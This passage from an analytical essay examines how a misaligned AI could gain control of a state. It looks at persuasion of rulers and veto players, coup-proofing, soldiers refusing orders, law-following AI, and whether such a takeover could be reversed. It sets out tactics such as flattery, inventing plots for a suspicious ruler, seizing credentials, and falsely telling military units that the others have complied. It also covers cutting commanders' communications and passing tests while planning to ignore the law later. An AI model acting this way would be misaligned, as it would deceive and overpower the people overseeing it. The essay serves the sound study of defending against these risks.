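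Svolik's cases also include regimes where controlling the leader would not have been enough. In June 1957 most of the Soviet Presidium, the party's top committee, voted to remove Nikita Khrushchev, but he appealed to the larger Central Committee and kept his job. In 1964 both bodies turned against him and removed him. An AI system that had manipulated only Khrushchev would still have had to deal with these committees. Harari's argument fits an AI-enabled autocracy, where such bodies no longer matter, better than it fits the Soviet Union or present-day China.

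### How many people have to agree

George Tsebelis's theory of veto players can be used to count the people an AI system would have to win over. In *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change policy. Adding a veto player can make change harder but never easier, and change is hardest when the players want very different things. An absolute ruler is the only veto player in his state. In a pluralistic society, two chambers of parliament and a president might all have to agree before the threat-ranking system could approve arrests.

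Suppose, hypothetically, that the system has a 2% chance of persuading any one person each time it tries. After ten attempts, the chance that it has persuaded a lone ruler is about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). After ten attempts on each of three veto players, the chance that it has persuaded all three is about 0.6% (0.18^3), assuming that those persuaded early do not change their minds.

However, counting offices can overstate how much protection they provide. Tsebelis points out that a veto player who wants the same things as another adds no further obstacle. If one party controls both chambers and the presidency, and everyone in it follows the leader, the AI system needs to persuade only the leader, and its chance of success is again 18%.

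Veto players also offer little protection against changes that don't need their agreement. For example, a ministry may be able to let software assign officers under existing law. Tsebelis argues that civil servants and judges have more freedom where there are many veto players, because legislators struggle to agree on a law to overrule them. An AI system inside a government agency could benefit from the same deadlock. Tsebelis's theory therefore supports Harari if the AI needs a sudden, formal transfer of power, but much less if it gains authority through a series of small administrative decisions.

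### Whether AI can persuade one well-guarded person

The strongest evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers instructed the AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, to persuade by providing information.

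The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Many of them could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
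| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their own conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

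AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. Persuasion depended more closely on how many factual claims a persuader made than on how many were accurate, and people mostly couldn't tell which were false.

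In the fourth experiment, AI competed with fundraisers from a British canvassing firm. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

A ruler would differ from the people in these experiments, who were online volunteers discussing issues on which most of them had little at stake. The debaters had also picked the proposals they thought easiest to argue for. Nobody told the volunteers whether they were talking to AI, but a ruler would know, and he would have other advisers with strong reasons to contradict it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, which would include a dictator's old comrades. AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among people who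 already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 for the less informed.

AI's effect on people's opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. An AI system that had to win over a president this year and a senate next year might lose the president's support while it worked on the senate. A single ruler who consulted the same system every morning would not have months to forget, although nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

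Persuasion experiments may also understate the danger of deception, because the participants could draw on everything else they had read and heard. A ruler whose AI adviser chooses which reports he sees might reach the wrong conclusion on his own, as Tiberius may have done about Agrippina. But the finding about speed suggests that a ruler could remove most of the advantage AI showed over skilled people by accepting only short written advice and having somebody check its factual claims.

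### Flattery and advice to officials

AI advisers can gain trust by agreeing with people as well as by arguing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In experiments with about 1,600 people, flattering answers made participants surer that they had been right in a personal quarrel and less willing to make up. Participants still rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more.

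Flattery would help an AI system keep a ruler's favor, but it mostly strengthens opinions the user already holds. It would give the system more authority only if the ruler already wanted that, for example because he hoped to get rid of his generals. Flattery would also be harder to correct in a ruler's private adviser than in a public chatbot. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering, after many users had noticed and complained. A private adviser's only user would be the ruler, who would not complain unless he disliked being praised.

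The evidence on officials is more reassuring. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary of algorithms, because they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring algorithm. The experiments also used single predictions about hypothetical cases, so they are a poor model of how a ruler would treat an AI adviser that had been right for years.

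Some heads of government already ask AI for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often consulted chatbots for a second opinion. The country's parliament and free press questioned him about it.

### Suspicious rulers

One objection to Harari is that dictators are hard to fool. A dictator who has survived for years among ambitious generals is probably more suspicious than the average president, and may be particularly wary of an adviser that keeps asking for more power.

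But a suspicious ruler can still judge badly. In 1941 Stalin dismissed repeated warnings from his own spies and from Britain that Germany was about to invade, partly because he suspected the British of trying to draw him into the war. Suspicion can also help a manipulator. Sejanus gained influence over the Roman emperor Tiberius by telling him about plots. An AI system that ranks threats could report new ones every day, and a ruler who distrusts everyone around him would have nobody to ask whether they are real.

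Dictators also protect themselves by dividing their armed forces, a practice that political scientists call coup-proofing. A ruler might set up a presidential guard, a secret police force and a militia that do not answer to the army. Using data on the security forces of 110 countries, Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that coup attempts were more likely to fail where rulers had such counterweights, because the rival forces had reasons to resist a takeover that would benefit the army. However, counterweights did not reliably deter attempts, and creating a new one raised the risk of an attempt over the following year.

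The rise in risk would apply to an AI-run guard force because it would be a new counterweight. Officers would see that it was about to make them unnecessary, and some might act against the ruler before it was ready. The ruler would then have more reason to install the guard before testing it properly and to give it wide authority from the start.

### Divided democracies and emergency powers

Another objection is that many veto players can be turned against one another. Harari himself told Tang that democracies were vulnerable to election manipulation. An AI system might gain authority from two rival parties by making each fear that the other would use it first. Every veto player would still have to agree, but each would be easier to persuade.

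Rivals may also depend on the same AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the most persuasive systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models argue for, even if every side had equal access. A misaligned model that advised the president, the senate leaders and the newspapers would have similar influence without any company intending it. The 0.6% in the example above is based on the three players deciding independently, which they would not do if they all took advice from one model.

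Democratic leaders with emergency powers can also be misled. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. In January 1933 German President Paul von Hindenburg, who had the constitutional power to govern by decree, appointed Hitler chancellor on the advice of a small circle that included his son. Four weeks later Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties. The government used it to arrest Communist members of parliament, and in March the remaining members voted by 444 to 94 to let the cabinet make laws without them. Persuading Hindenburg had made it much easier to overcome the other veto players.

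Emergency powers do not always let a leader act unchecked. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly voted within hours to end it. Harari's comparison is therefore weakest for democracies in which a leader can act alone without being quickly overruled. Such a democracy is vulnerable in much the same way as an autocracy, though usually for a limited time and over fewer decisions.

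### When the rival guards are AI systems

Coup-proofing works because the rival forces have different interests. A militia commander resists the army's coup because he would lose his post, his budget and perhaps his life. In an AI-enabled autocracy, AI systems would do most of these forces' work, and two guard forces running copies of the same model would not have such opposing interests. If one had acquired a misaligned goal in training, the other would probably share it.

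Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having such a goal. If two guard forces both use it, there is a 10% chance that both are misaligned. If the second force instead uses a model from a different developer, with its own independent 10% chance, the chance that both are misaligned falls to 1%. The real figure would be somewhere in between, since developers train their models on similar data with similar methods. Two misaligned systems with different goals might oppose each other, or they might cooperate against the ruler if both would gain from his losing control.

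In the conversation that Barmé published, Tang recommended that ordinary citizens do something like this by having several AI assistants that compare notes. If one repeatedly acted against its owner's interests, the others could give a warning. Harari agreed that having many actors would help. A ruler could adopt the same idea. Of the defences dictators have used, keeping rivals separate is the one that could still work best after AI replaces human guards.

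Using separate developers would leave the ruler with less of the power he was trying to secure, though. Each would need its own engineers, computing capacity and secrets, and any of those engineers could help a human rival overthrow him. Svolik's figures suggest that dictators have good reason to worry about this, so many would probably prefer a single supplier that they believed they controlled.

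## Refusal by soldiers and officials as a barrier to takeover

Suppose the threat-ranking system has gained the authority it sought and now orders the arrest of the engineers who propose to replace it. In a present-day state, police officers would have to collect each engineer from her home, a custody officer would have to lock her up, and a prosecutor and a judge would have to find grounds for holding her. Any of these people might ask what she had done. The fourth of the five steps depends on whether they would refuse and whether their refusal would stop the order from being carried out. In the earlier worked example, the two kinds of society differed most at this step.

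### Why a ruler needs cooperation

The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of resistance on this dependence. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: his authority, the number of people who obey him, their skills, their habits of obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation. Even to punish people who refuse to cooperate, a ruler needs police and soldiers, and something other than punishment has to keep them on his side.

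Sharp adds that a ruler who wants more detailed control needs more help. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989 and relied on well over 100,000 informers, in a country of some 16 million.

Officials can matter as much as soldiers. In March 1920, right-wing officers and politicians seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Workers went on strike, many senior civil servants refused to take his orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. Kapp gave up after four days.

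Sharp argues that noncooperation has to be widespread and last through repression to succeed, and that people usually need organisations that can act independently of the ruler, such as unions, churches and town councils. A ruler who has destroyed these can deal with his opponents one at a time.

A ruler can also hire people who have no ties to his subjects. Bahrain's monarchy had recruited many of its police abroad before mass protests broke out in 2011. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to support the monarchy, and the protests failed. Foreign recruits are perhaps the nearest historical equivalent of automated police, although they can still resign, go home or change sides.

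### What the record of protest campaigns shows

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns achieved their aims 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They argue that soldiers and officials are more willing to abandon a government when the people they face are unarmed.

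It also measured defections by the security forces, which it defined as large-scale failures to carry out orders, not ordinary desertion. Defections happened in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. After adjustment for other factors, a nonviolent campaign with defections was 46 times more likely to succeed than one without.

The factor of 46 applies to the odds of success, not the probability. If a campaign would otherwise have a 20% chance of success, its odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives 11.5 to 1, or a probability of about 92%.

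Stephan and Chenoweth's estimate probably overstates how much defections by soldiers help campaigns succeed. It rests on 94 campaigns, and the data do not show whether soldiers stopped obeying before the government began to lose or because it was losing. Stephan and Chenoweth say that their design cannot establish causation and that their list probably omits campaigns crushed at the very start. They also expected defections to be more likely in nonviolent campaigns than in violent ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without a major breakdown in the security forces. Civilian officials may have mattered more in some of these, as in several of the European revolutions of 1989.

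Refusal may also be becoming somewhat less effective. Chenoweth later found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen to about a third in the 2010s.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 a committee that included the KGB's chief, Vladimir Kryuchkov, and the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, tried to seize power from the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, resisted from the parliament building in Moscow, where large crowds gathered to protect him.

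The Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men Who Had the Guts to Say No* reports the account Yeltsin gave in a television interview a few days later. He said the KGB had ordered its anti-terrorist unit, Alpha, to storm the building at 6 p.m. on 20 August and capture or shoot him. Superiors threatened about 20 Alpha commanders one by one with court martial and execution, but none of them agreed. The attack was postponed to 8 p.m., 10 p.m., 1 a.m. and then 3 a.m., and by dawn the coup was collapsing.

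Alpha's commander, Viktor Karpukhin, later said that his men could have taken the building in under half an hour, but that many people would have died. According to the Irish Times article *KGB general who refused to obey orders and arrest Yeltsin*, other Alpha officers said that he had at first meant to obey. In a poll of his officers, all of them reportedly considered the order illegal.

Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroops, also claims in The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011) that he refused an order to arrest Yeltsin on the evening of 19 August, and that he then telephoned Karpukhin, who agreed to refuse as well.

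Brusstar and Jones (1995), in *The Russian Military's Role in Politics*, describe less resistance within the military. Grachev had attended two planning sessions before the coup. On 20 August he and other commanders met to plan the assault on parliament, and nobody refused. Grachev testified that he thought it a "dubious idea" but kept his opinion to himself. Nearly all the senior commanders had obeyed the order to bring tanks into Moscow, and only a few troops joined Yeltsin. By their account, Yazov stopped the advance when he heard how large the crowds were, because an assault would have meant a massacre and perhaps civil war.

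Accounts of outright refusal deserve some suspicion, because men who had avoided taking sides had good reason to describe themselves as resisters once the coup had failed. But the sources agree that commanders were willing to move troops around the city and unwilling to fire on the people there, and Brusstar and Jones also think this reluctance doomed the coup. The crowds and the officers made each other more effective, since a crowd deters an attack only if someone in the chain of command objects to killing the people in it.

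### Beijing, May 1989

On 18 May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian's superiors summoned him and ordered him to send 15,000 soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into Beijing, where students were leading huge protests. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, one of China's best units. According to the transcript of his trial, published as Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he told them that the protests needed a political solution, that the police should be enough if force was necessary, and that the army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He also said that carrying out such an order might make a man "a sinner of history", and that his superiors could appoint him and could also dismiss him.

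They insisted that he at least pass the order on. Xu relayed it by phone to Wang Fuyi, the army's political commissar, but said he disagreed with it and would not command the operation. He told the court that the unit should carry out the order but that he was unwilling to take part.

General Xu Qinxian refused orders to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing, and it went in without him. Troops opened fire on civilians on the night of 3 June 1989, about two weeks after the government had declared martial law. Xu lost his command, and a military court sentenced him in secret, according to NTD's *Rare Video Emerges of Chinese General's Secret Trial for Defying Tiananmen Orders*.

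Xu was far more senior than anyone in Alpha and refused more clearly, but his refusal did not stop the operation. The state had plenty of other officers who could command the 38th Group Army. The plotters in Moscow had few other units trained to storm a defended building, and those units were also reluctant. Refusal therefore works best when the person refusing is hard to replace, or when the likely replacements refuse too.

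### A false alarm in 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported an American missile launch, then four more. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) reports that he dismissed the alarm as false and broke his instructions by not reporting it to his superiors. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he did report to his commander, but said that the system was giving false information. He was not at all certain. Ground radar had not confirmed any missiles, and a real first strike would probably have involved far more than five. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

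Petrov kept a machine's mistake from going up the chain of command with a human endorsement. Popular accounts that credit him with preventing a nuclear war probably overstate his role, because the Soviet leadership would have had other officers and instruments to consult before launching anything.

The case gives only limited support for human involvement. A better-designed system could itself have checked the satellite warning against radar, and another officer on duty that night might have believed the computer. But Petrov could doubt the system because he was not part of it. If the threat-ranking system in the interior ministry both reported the threat and ordered the response, nobody outside it could question the report before the order was given.

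### An order to a machine

An officer who receives an order can think about who sent it, whether it is legal and what it will do to the people it affects. A conventional machine checks only that the command is valid, for example that it carries the right code. An AI system could consider the same things as the officer, but whether it then hesitated would depend on its training. A ruler who fears a coup would want it to obey him without hesitation.

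This obedience does not protect the ruler against a system acting in his name. If the threat-ranking system obtains his credentials, or already issues routine orders on his behalf, the automated units treat its commands as his. Human guards are harder to take over in this way because they know the ruler's voice and habits and can ask him whether an order is his. If he told them in person to ignore the orders coming through the computers, they could decide to follow him. Automated units would follow whichever source their designers had programmed them to accept, and the system might control that source.

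*Gradual Disempowerment* observes that states that failed to meet basic human needs eventually fell because they relied on people. A state with automated police could fail to meet those needs without its police deserting or refusing orders.

Human refusal would be a limited barrier to a misaligned system, because people refuse orders that they can see are wrong. Xu knew he was sending armed troops into a city full of protesters, and Alpha's officers could see the crowd. Two police officers with a properly signed warrant for one engineer would see nothing unusual. A system that proceeded by small, legal-looking steps might meet no resistance from a fully human police force until the takeover was mostly complete. Human refusal is a better barrier at the end of a takeover, when the system has to use force openly or ignore a ruler who is trying to switch it off.

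### Ten units

A simple calculation shows how much it matters that units can refuse separately. Suppose a country's armed forces consist of ten units, and a takeover needs at least six of them to comply. If each complies with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance that six or more do so is

Σ C(10, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(10−k), for k from 6 to 10

which is about 5%. Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of ten. If one AI model commands all ten units, they comply as a block or not at all, so the chance is 30%.

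| Chance that a unit complies | Ten separate units | One model commanding all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.3 | about 5% | 30% |
| 0.5 | about 38% | 50% |
| 0.7 | about 85% | 70% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | 90% |

Ten separate units are safer than a single model when the chance of compliance is 0.3, but the single model is safer at 0.7. The two are equally safe at about 0.58. Dispersed refusal therefore protects a society only if most units would refuse. If most would obey, it is very likely that enough of the ten will go along, whereas a single model might still refuse for all ten.

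The result also depends on how many units a takeover needs. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. If three of ten units were enough, and each unit independently complied with probability 0.3, a takeover would succeed about 62% of the time, about twice the figure for the single model.

A ruler can weaken this barrier by automating only part of his army. Suppose a takeover needs six of ten units, automated units always carry out the order, and each human unit independently complies with probability 0.3. Automating two units raises the chance of reaching six from 5% to 19%. The chance is 58% with four automated units and 83% with five, and with six the takeover no longer depends on the human units.

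The table also understates the risk from the single model in the case that matters most here. The 30% makes sense if the ruler gives an order that the model's training may lead it to reject. But if the model itself has acquired a misaligned goal and the order serves that goal, the units it commands will almost certainly comply. The comparison is then between a nearly 100% chance of compliance and whatever ten human units would do.

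### Soldiers who watch one another

Human units do not decide independently either. Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and about 300 hours of interviews with participants. It treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what the others are doing (Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Plotters win by convincing the rest of the army that nearly everyone already supports them, which is one reason they try to capture the main radio station. Officers told Singh that they had backed the side they thought more likely to win (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*).

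Human units have a smaller advantage over a single model than the first calculation suggests if their decisions are correlated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rumour of success spreads through the army. Each unit complies with probability 0.55 if it spreads and 0.05 if it doesn't, so the average is still 0.3. But the chance that at least six units comply is now about 25%, because it is about 50% when the rumour spreads and almost zero when it doesn't. That is much closer to the single model's 30% than to the 5% for independent units.

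Coordination can also spread refusal. If Grachev did telephone Karpukhin, each man could refuse knowing that the other would too. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, 26 of 40 volunteers gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest level. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, only 4 of 40 did so.

An AI system that ran the army's communications could discourage refusal by telling every unit that the others had already complied. It could also block contact between commanders, such as that between Pavel Grachev and Viktor Karpukhin during the 1991 Soviet coup attempt. Keeping human soldiers would then give less protection than one would expect from their number, unless commanders could communicate through a channel the system did not control.

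### When people obey

The strongest reason to doubt that people would refuse is how often they have carried out atrocious orders. The historian Christopher Browning describes one case in *Ordinary Men* (1992). In July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp told the roughly 500 men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, many of them middle-aged working men from Hamburg, to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów in occupied Poland. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen accepted. The battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of the men in the firing squads dropped out after the shooting began, and he found no sign that anyone suffered serious punishment for refusing.

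If compliance is around 0.8 or 0.9, the ten-unit table is not reassuring. It is hard to say how closely Józefów resembles an order that would help an AI system take over. The policemen there shot people whom years of propaganda had taught them to despise, whereas Alpha's officers would have been shooting at fellow citizens in their own capital. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same court records as Browning, blamed a specifically German antisemitism, in which case the battalion's behaviour is weaker evidence about armies in general. Browning put more weight on conformity and deference to authority, which any army relies on. A misaligned system that wanted obedience would presumably start by ordering the police to act against a group they already disliked.

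### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could try to build AI soldiers and officials that refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents, particularly those doing government work, should refuse to break the law even when their principal tells them to. Otherwise a government could staff itself with what they call "AI henchmen", which obey their principal regardless of the law. Forethought makes a similar recommendation and describes a scenario in which an army, under pressure from a rival power, rushes to buy robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Their training doesn't specify which comes first, so in some circumstances they obey illegal orders.

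A reliable law-following AI system could be a better barrier than people because it would have no career to protect or comrades to impress. If a single model refused illegal orders 99% of the time, a takeover that depended on it would succeed 1% of the time. A takeover that needed at least six of ten human units, each complying independently with probability 0.3, would succeed about 5% of the time.

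But a decent officer may refuse an order that the law allows. Alpha's officers reportedly thought their order was illegal, and a law-following AI might have agreed. In Beijing, however, the government had declared martial law, and prosecutors charged Xu with disobeying martial law orders. An AI that followed Chinese law as the authorities interpreted it would probably have obeyed the order to enter the city. In an AI-enabled autocracy, the ruler writes the law and appoints anyone who might interpret it, so law-following AI would restrain him very little. It would do more in a pluralistic society, where a court could tell the AI that its orders were illegal.

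Reliability is a separate problem, and the more serious one for misalignment, because nobody can rely on a misaligned system to refuse. Developers teach a system to follow the law through the same kind of training that might leave it with a goal nobody intended. The system might refuse illegal orders in every test, then ignore the law once it controlled the police. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra shows that developers cannot yet count on even much simpler limits.

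Law-following AI could still help against a misaligned system if the two were separate. If the threat-ranking system ordered an illegal arrest and the police robots ran on a different developer's model that was sound, the robots' refusal would stop the arrest, much as a stubborn police officer's would. This protection disappears if both run on the same model, or if the misaligned system is allowed to update the robots. Forethought recommends that militaries buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Both rules would also limit what one misaligned system could command.

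An AI system that may reject orders it considers illegal could also reject a legitimate order to shut down, if it misjudged the law or pretended to. Xu's defence lawyer argued that his client had only declined to act, which was different from obstructing the troops or inciting them to rebel. A developer could similarly allow a system to decline orders but forbid it to interfere with anyone who tries to stop, replace or retrain it. It is uncertain whether training can make a very capable system respect that limit.

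### Automated force in 2026

Armed forces in 2026 still relied on people for most decisions to use force, but their rules generally did not guarantee that this would continue. The American military's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, though most of them need a review by senior officials first. The defence secretary could change the directive without Congress's approval.

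In January 2026 the Pentagon told its officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic would not agree to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, partly because it considered the models too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use them in those ways, but that a supplier should not set the limits. In February it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. A company's refusal is a new kind of independent check that applies before any soldier or machine receives an order. It is fragile because a government can turn to another supplier, and a dictator could imprison the executives.

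In late 2025 more than 150 states voted at the United Nations to keep working towards rules on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against. The secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but there was none at the start of that year.

In the war in Ukraine, software can steer some drones through the last part of their flight to a target that a person has chosen, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported attacking a Russian position near Kharkiv with only drones and ground robots. People operated these machines remotely, and any operator could have stopped. Remote operation reduces the number of people who have to agree to an attack, but it still requires some.

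Police have automated the detection of offences far more than arrests. Speed cameras generate fines with little human involvement, but when facial recognition identifies someone, police usually send an officer to stop them. The European Union's AI Act forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police robots use deadly force in extreme cases and reversed the decision about a week later after public protests. In the invented interior ministry, today's technology could find the engineer and lock her out of her accounts, but human officers would still have to take her away.

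Officials may lose their ability to refuse before soldiers do, because administrative coercion can be automated without robots. From 2015 Australia's welfare agency used software to compare benefit payments with averaged tax records and to demand repayment of supposed debts, a scheme known as Robodebt. Staff who had previously checked such cases warned that many of the debts were wrong, but the agency kept sending the demands. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. It abandoned the method in November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

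## Whether a takeover could be reversed

Australia undid Robodebt after a woman who had received one of the demands took the government to court. The last of the five steps concerns whether people could similarly undo an AI system's takeover of a whole state.

People trying to reverse a takeover would have to know that it had happened and be able to talk to one another. They would need weapons, electricity, computers and money that the AI did not control, and enough skilled people to run the state without it. They would also need a leader they all accepted, because people who resist separately are easy to defeat.

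| What people need | Fully automated autocracy | Pluralistic state |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the takeover | Orders still carry the ruler's name | Judges, reporters and officials see different parts of the system's work |
| A way to communicate | The system runs the networks and monitors them | Several companies own the networks |
| Weapons, power, computing and money | Nearly all belong to the state, so the system has them | Armed services, firms, regions and households each hold some |
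| Skills | Most of the officials left years ago | Some offices and companies still do the work themselves |
| Someone to rally to | The ruler, if he is alive and people want him back | Elected politicians, judges and commanders |

If AI took over an automated autocracy, daily life might hardly change, since machines already issue orders in the ruler's name. The ruler would probably notice first, when one of his instructions had no effect. A pluralistic state has more people who could notice, but they may not understand what they see. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that her big worry about AI and power is that society could lose the ability to tell what is happening, because events move too fast or powerful people deliberately confuse everyone else.

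People can sometimes coordinate without the internet or mobile phones. The Egyptian government cut off both on 28 January 2011, but the protests against President Hosni Mubarak grew, and he resigned two weeks later. However, Egyptians already knew whom they were protesting against, and the soldiers they faced were human.

Ordinary equipment that attackers cannot reach can save a system. In December 2015 hackers opened circuit breakers at about 30 Ukrainian substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove out, closed the breakers by hand and restored the supply within about six hours. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped the network of the shipping company Maersk, including nearly every copy of the directory that controls who may log in. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it. Governments tend to scrap manual controls and spare equipment to save money.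 An autocrat has another reason to do so, because a plotter could use any radio network or armoury that his AI cannot reach.

After Germany invaded Norway in April 1940, it demanded that King Haakon VII appoint Vidkun Quisling, the leader of a small fascist party, as prime minister. The king refused, escaped to London and became a symbol of the resistance. In an AI-enabled autocracy, the only such figure would be the ruler, and his subjects might not risk their lives to restore his control of a police force he had used against them. An AI takeover could then last partly because nobody wanted the previous government back.

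### How dictatorships have ended

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* names three things that have brought down totalitarian regimes: foreign enemies, resistance at home, and the "succession problem", in which a regime softens or collapses once a harsh leader is gone. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers whether such regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. In excerpts posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that Hitler's rule ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years, that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao's death.

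Caplan concludes that succession is the key to a long-lived regime, and that totalitarian states face a dilemma over it. To keep up with freer countries, they have to let their future leaders learn from abroad, but those leaders may stop believing in the system once they see how other people live. A state that shuts out foreign influence keeps its heirs loyal but falls behind. On Econlib (2010) he blamed the Soviet collapse on the "half-hearted Communists" of Mikhail Gorbachev's generation, and wrote that Stalin would have held on by murdering a few million people. This is speculation, and it leaves out the Soviet economy and the officers who would not fire on the crowds in 1991.

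Other evidence suggests that a ruler's death is less dangerous to a regime than Caplan implies. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. The communist parties of the Soviet Union and China stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, although they became much less murderous. Such softening would still help people hoping to reverse a takeover, because it would give them room to organise.

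The numbers below are invented, but they show how much depends on which endings remain possible.

| How the regime can end | Ordinary dictatorship, chance per year | Human ruler with obedient AI | Misaligned AI in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders overthrow the ruler | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| The ruler dies and his successors change course | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| The population rises up | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| A foreign power defeats the regime | 1% | 1% | 1% |
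| Chance of lasting 50 years | about 3% | about 22% | about 61% |

The zeros are an oversimplification. Two AI systems from different developers might come into conflict, which would resemble a split in the elite, and an uprising might succeed if the system depended on human workers somewhere. But the main causes of past collapses required officials and soldiers who could change sides, or a ruler who could die. Foreign defeat is the only ending in the table whose risk would stay largely the same under an AI's rule. If the AI also made the country stronger and halved that risk, the regime's chance of lasting 50 years would be about 78%.

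*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could also prevent the slow drift in values that has changed every human institution. A state could store digital copies of its goals in several places. For example, it could keep three copies, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption in a given year, and restore any copy that differed from the other two. The goals could then change only if at least two copies were corrupted in the same year, which has about a 0.03% chance of happening. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that an institution with overwhelming economic and military power could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

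That argument assumes AI systems that faithfully carry out the goals they are given, so it applies more to a dictator who has solved alignment than to an AI that has escaped his control. A misaligned system that wanted to build a more capable successor would face its own alignment problem, since the successor might not share its goals. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that this could make such systems cautious about upgrading themselves. But a change in the system's goals would not necessarily help people, because the system would still control the police.

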